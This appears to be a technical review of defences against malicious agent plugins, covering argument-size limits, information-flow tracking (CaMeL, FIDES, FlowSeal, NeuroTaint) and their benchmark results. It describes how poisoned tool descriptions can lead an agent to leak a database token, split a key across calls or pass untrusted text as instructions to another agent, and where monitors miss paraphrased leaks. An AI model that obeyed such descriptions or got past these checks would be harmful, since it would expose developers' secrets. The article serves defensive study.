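The specification's example of a tool that adds two numbers shows how loose a schema can be. The schema sets no range for either number and doesn't forbid additional fields. Requiring a number is also a weak limit, because the data format allows numbers with hundreds of digits, enough to encode a key.

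*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists unrestricted text fields for values such as recipients and web addresses among the common mistakes in plugin design. The NSA advises checking every call against a well-defined schema, expected ranges and a maximum size. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also recommends typed arguments and caps on the size and rate of output. The client has to enforce these limits itself if the plugin is malicious.

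### How much a small argument can carry

Defenders can calculate the effect of these limits. A field with *N* permitted values can carry at most log₂ *N* bits of information, and the capacities of several fields add up.

A call to a tool that accepts two 32-bit numbers can carry at most 64 bits. Stealing a 256-bit key this way therefore takes at least four calls. A four-kilobyte settings file contains 32,768 bits, so stealing it uncompressed would take 512 calls.

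| What the client allows in one call | Maximum capacity | Minimum calls for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 characters of plain text | About 6,555 bits | 1 |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 64 bits | 4 |
| One 32-bit number and two names from a list of 32 units | 42 bits | 7 |
| One of a million distances and the same two names | About 30 bits | 9 |

Removing the text field helps most, because it could carry 25 complete keys in a single call. Each stricter limit after that helps only a little, because halving the number of permitted values reduces what a call can carry by only one bit.

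The table counts only what the arguments can carry, and the timing and number of calls could carry a little more. But a real theft would probably need extra calls, because the model would have to turn the key into numbers and split it up without a mistake. When Lan and colleagues' agent had to send a key in four pieces, it contacted the attacker in 77% of runs, down from 99%.

A limit on size works only if the client also limits the number of calls. If the developer asks for one distance and the agent calls the converter seven times, the client can refuse the extra calls. It could instead ask the developer to approve them, but that is a weaker defence, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. A patient attacker could still take 42 bits from each legitimate request and have the whole key after seven conversions, unless the key had changed. The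 client could prevent most of this by requiring the number in the call to appear in the developer's request, as 26.2 does, but then the agent could no longer convert a figure it had calculated itself.

Many plugins can't work under such limits. Email and translation plugins, for example, have to accept whole paragraphs. The client can restrict who receives an email and search the text for known secrets, but the message may pass both checks if the agent has paraphrased part of the settings file.

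## Tracking where outgoing data came from

Provenance tracking can catch even a paraphrase of the settings file, because it doesn't depend on what the outgoing text looks like. The client labels data when the agent reads it, copies the label to anything made from that data, and checks the labels before each tool call. Computer scientists developed this idea, called information flow control, for ordinary programs in the 1970s.

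### The rule

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels that list who may read each piece of data. Write *R*(*x*) for the permitted readers of *x*. If the agent or a tool makes new data *z* from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, only someone who may read all the inputs may read the result:

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ)

A call that sends arguments *a*₁ to *a*ₖ to a destination *d* goes ahead only if *d* may read every argument:

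*d* ∈ *R*(*a*₁) ∩ *R*(*a*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*a*ₖ)

In the running example, only the developer and the database may read the database token. The unit converter may receive the figure 26.2 because it comes from the developer's own request, which Costa and colleagues treat as public by default. If a poisoned description gets the agent to add the token to the call, that argument has the same permitted readers as the token. The converter is not one of them, so the client refuses the call.

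Encoding the token first makes no difference, because the encoded text is derived from the token and so has the same two permitted readers. The same applies to a number that the agent calculates from a few of the token's characters.

Costa and colleagues also label data as trusted or untrusted. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and the client can refuse an important action, such as a bank transfer, if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

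### Why a language model makes this hard

The rule depends on the client tracking which data went into each result. The client can do this for an ordinary program because each line of code specifies its inputs. But a language model generates text from its whole context, with no record of which parts it used.

The safe assumption is that everything in the context influenced everything the model wrote, but this can make the client block harmless requests, a problem researchers call label creep. Suppose the developer asks for help with a database connection in the morning, and the agent reads the settings file. In the afternoon, in the same session, the developer asks for 26.2 miles in kilometres. The file's contents are still in the context, so the client has to assume that 26.2 might depend on them, and it blocks the conversion.

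This cautious labelling can severely reduce how many tasks an agent completes, even when nobody is attacking. Costa and colleagues tested it with a simple agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The share of tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20% for messaging. It didn't fall for travel, because the policies let many travel tools run even after untrusted data had entered the context.

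Dividing the work among several agents reduces the spread of restrictive labels a little, since each agent has its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of five agents in different arrangements. When four of a task's 20 tool calls brought in sensitive data, the share of calls under a restrictive label was about five percentage points higher when agents sent messages through a central agent than when they contacted each other directly. No arrangement stopped the spread, so they conclude that a practical system also needs declassification, a controlled way to remove a label. Their simulation contained no language model, so it measures how labels spread rather than how often real work fails.

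The client could instead label only text that the model has visibly copied, which blocks much less but misses paraphrases. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents 200 test scenarios in which data from a labelled source reaches or influences an outgoing call. In 140 of them, matching copied text was not enough to establish the connection.

### Keeping the data out of the planner's context

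CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, keeps labelled data away from the model that makes the decisions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
3. If a step involves understanding text, such as finding a distance in an email, a second model with no tools does it. The answer goes to the interpreter, and the planner never reads the email.
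4. Before each tool call, the interpreter gives the arguments and their tags to a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call.

Because the interpreter runs ordinary code, it can track which values went into each argument. If the developer asks the agent to convert a distance mentioned in an email, the number carries the email's label. The rule can therefore block too much. If only the sender and recipients may read the email, the converter cannot receive even the number.

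FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES gives the planner a variable name instead of the data. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the label of its contents. FIDES can therefore choose its next step after reading a file, whereas CaMeL can only follow branches that the planner wrote in advance.

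FIDES can also ask a second model a yes-or-no question, and a policy may let the answer through because it carries only one bit. This exception is sensible for a single answer, but 256 answers could leak an entire 256-bit key.

### Judging what the outgoing text contains

In September, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlowSeal, which lets the agent read private records and checks what it writes afterwards. Software outside the agent intercepts every call that writes or shares data. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient isn't on an approved list, the software sends the records and the proposed text to a separate model, which returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. In the afternoon example, this model would find no connection between 26.2 miles and the tokens, so the conversion would go ahead.

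The checker can recognise many paraphrases, and it never reads the conversation in which an attacker may have misled the agent. But the protection now depends on a model's judgement, and Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as its main cause of missed leaks. They also replaced the checker with a fixed answer:

| Decision when the agent has read private records | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
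|---|---|---|
| Always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| Ask the checker | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The leaks come from an attack in which someone asks the agent to fill in a shared document. The policy of always blocking stopped all the ordinary work, partly because the simulated data owners ignored every request for permission. The difference between 1.3% and 0.5% could be due to chance.

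NeuroTaint, a system from Cai and colleagues (April 2026), reads the agent's log after the event, so it can't block anything. It looks first for copied text, then for text with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. It also stores labels alongside the agent's memory, so it can connect a document the agent read on Monday to a report it wrote on Thursday. After a theft, this audit can show the developer which token to cancel.

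### How the four performed

The figures for CaMeL come from two later tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) re-ran CaMeL on AgentDojo to compare it with a rival system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave CaMeL to each agent in a team and tried five models. The two tests used different attacks and measured success differently, so the rows don't form a ranking.

| System | Test | Attacks or leaks that got through | Tasks completed | Other cost |
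|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, one agent | AgentDojo, 629 attacks | None | 30% | Not given |
| CaMeL, team of agents | AgentDojo adapted for teams, 949 attacks per model | 0.2%, against 12.9% without CaMeL | 21.6 points fewer than without CaMeL, on a separate industrial benchmark | Someone must document every tool's output format in advance |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | None, against 152 attacks without protection | 50%, against 84% without protection | Extra model calls, no figure given |
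| FlowSeal | 1,054 scenarios from three privacy benchmarks | 0–3.3% of sensitive items | 72%, against 76% for the best other defence | $0.017 and 37% more time per run |
| NeuroTaint | 400 scenarios, half with a real flow | Missed 13 of 200 flows, with 16 false alarms | Doesn't affect the agent's work | 0.25 seconds per execution unit |

CaMeL and FIDES stopped nearly all attacks but failed to complete many ordinary tasks. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent was under the same policies and completed only 42%. CaMeL completed 30%, which may be unfairly low because the developers of a competing system had to adapt it to the benchmark. Their own system completed 61%.

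Stronger models lose fewer points when they use CaMeL. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points. But GPT-5.5 had already resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the tests showed no benefit to offset its loss. The researchers warn that this result does not show that GPT-5.5 is immune, because an attacker who adapts to the model might do better.

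In every attack that got past CaMeL in those tests, one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, and the second agent treated the text as a request from its user. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass untrusted text separately from the instructions, with its labels attached, no attack succeeded, and task completion fell by about another three points.

FlowSeal's 72% comes from tasks that didn't require any private data. In another experiment, the requests were legitimate and the data's owner was willing to consent. An agent with FlowSeal shared only 33% of the items, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested, mostly because it asked for consent less often. So FlowSeal blocks too much when private data is needed.

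Cai and colleagues also report that FIDES found only 108 of the 200 flows in their benchmark and raised 106 false alarms. I don't think that comparison is a fair basis for judging FIDES.

The test used FIDES as an alarm, although its designers built it to prevent flows by hiding data. FIDES raised no alarms on four of the 20 agent frameworks in the benchmark, which suggests that it was not connected to them properly. Those four frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses.

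### A poisoned description counts as trusted

None of these results shows how well tracking stops tool poisoning, because AgentDojo's attacks arrive in the data that tools return, such as emails and web pages. CaMeL and FIDES both trust tool descriptions, which the planner reads before it plans anything. A poisoned description could therefore lead CaMeL's planner to write a program that opens the settings file and passes it to the converter. Only a policy on who may read the data would stop that program, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such policies.

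With FIDES, the outcome depends on the policy the client applies. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Its policy lets a tool send data out if the recipient is allowed to read it, or if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. The second condition lets users share private data on purpose. But if a poisoned description counts as trusted, the same condition lets the agent send the settings file to the converter.

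Labelling every description untrusted wouldn't work either, because the descriptions are in the context from the start and would make every later decision untrusted too. For secrets, the client should apply the permitted-readers rule without the second condition. The converter then can't receive the token, whether or not its description is honest.

FlowSeal's interceptor is in the right place to catch a stolen file passed as an argument, but Shim and colleagues excluded malicious tools, poisoned descriptions and prompt injection from their study. The attackers they studied were outsiders who persuaded the agent to share information.

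### Who assigns the labels

The rule fails if a label is wrong. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it. For the trust labels in their AgentDojo test, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their result shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but not how often a real client, which has no list of attacks in advance, would label data correctly.

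The client is well placed to label the settings file because it can locate the file and match each token to its server. It should label each token separately. If the whole file had one label, only the developer would be allowed to read it, since the database may not read the code host's token and the code host may not read the database's. The agent then couldn't send the database token even to the database. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists deciding how finely to label among the main difficulties, because a model's context mixes text from many sources.

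The extra copies of secrets that GitGuardian found on each machine are harder to track, because a copy in a build log has no label unless the client labels every local file. The safest default is to let only the developer read a local file until someone decides otherwise, though this requires more exceptions. A plugin's author should have no say in what the plugin may receive.

### When the user must approve an exception

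Some calls that break the rule are legitimate. A developer may want a remote plugin to translate a private letter, for example. The client therefore has to prompt the developer for approval. With the labels, the prompt can show that an argument came from the settings file, even if the text is encoded and unreadable to a person.

Kolluri and colleagues distinguish between approving a call and endorsing data (declaring untrusted data trusted). If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once or approve ten separate actions. Prudentia has no equivalent for secrecy, so a user can't declare a private file public in one step. Whether private data should be shared usually depends on the situation, so the user decides call by call. FlowSeal's requests for consent name the records, the recipient and the purpose.

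Tracking can reduce approval prompts, because the client asks the user only about calls that break the rule. On AgentDojo, basic tracking cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, and Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer than FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues counted these approvals without any attacks and assumed that the user would always say yes, so they didn't test whether people would refuse a call that steals data.

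### What the plugin's own code does

A tracker follows only data that passes through the agent, so it can't stop a local converter that uses its own code to send out the settings file. The studies of FIDES, Prudentia and FlowSeal all assume that the tools' code isn't malicious.

A dishonest plugin could also remove a label by hiding what it read. In FIDES, a tool's result takes on the labels of its arguments and of everything the tool may have read, so the client has to know what the tool could read. Suppose the converter secretly reads the database token and returns it with the answer. The client knows only about the public arguments it sent, so it labels the result public, and the agent may then pass the token to any other plugin.

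A sandbox beneath the tracker closes both gaps, because a converter that can't open the file can't send the token or return it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email lets through a plausible email containing stolen data. The tracker can stop such an email.

Coding agents raise the same problem with their own commands, since one command can run a script that reads many files. AgentDojo has no coding tasks, so its results don't cover this. A cautious client would run each command in a sandbox and give the output the labels of every file the sandbox let the command open. If the sandbox allows access to the whole home folder, no plugin may receive any of the output. Limiting the sandbox to fewer files reduces the amount of ordinary work the tracker has to block.
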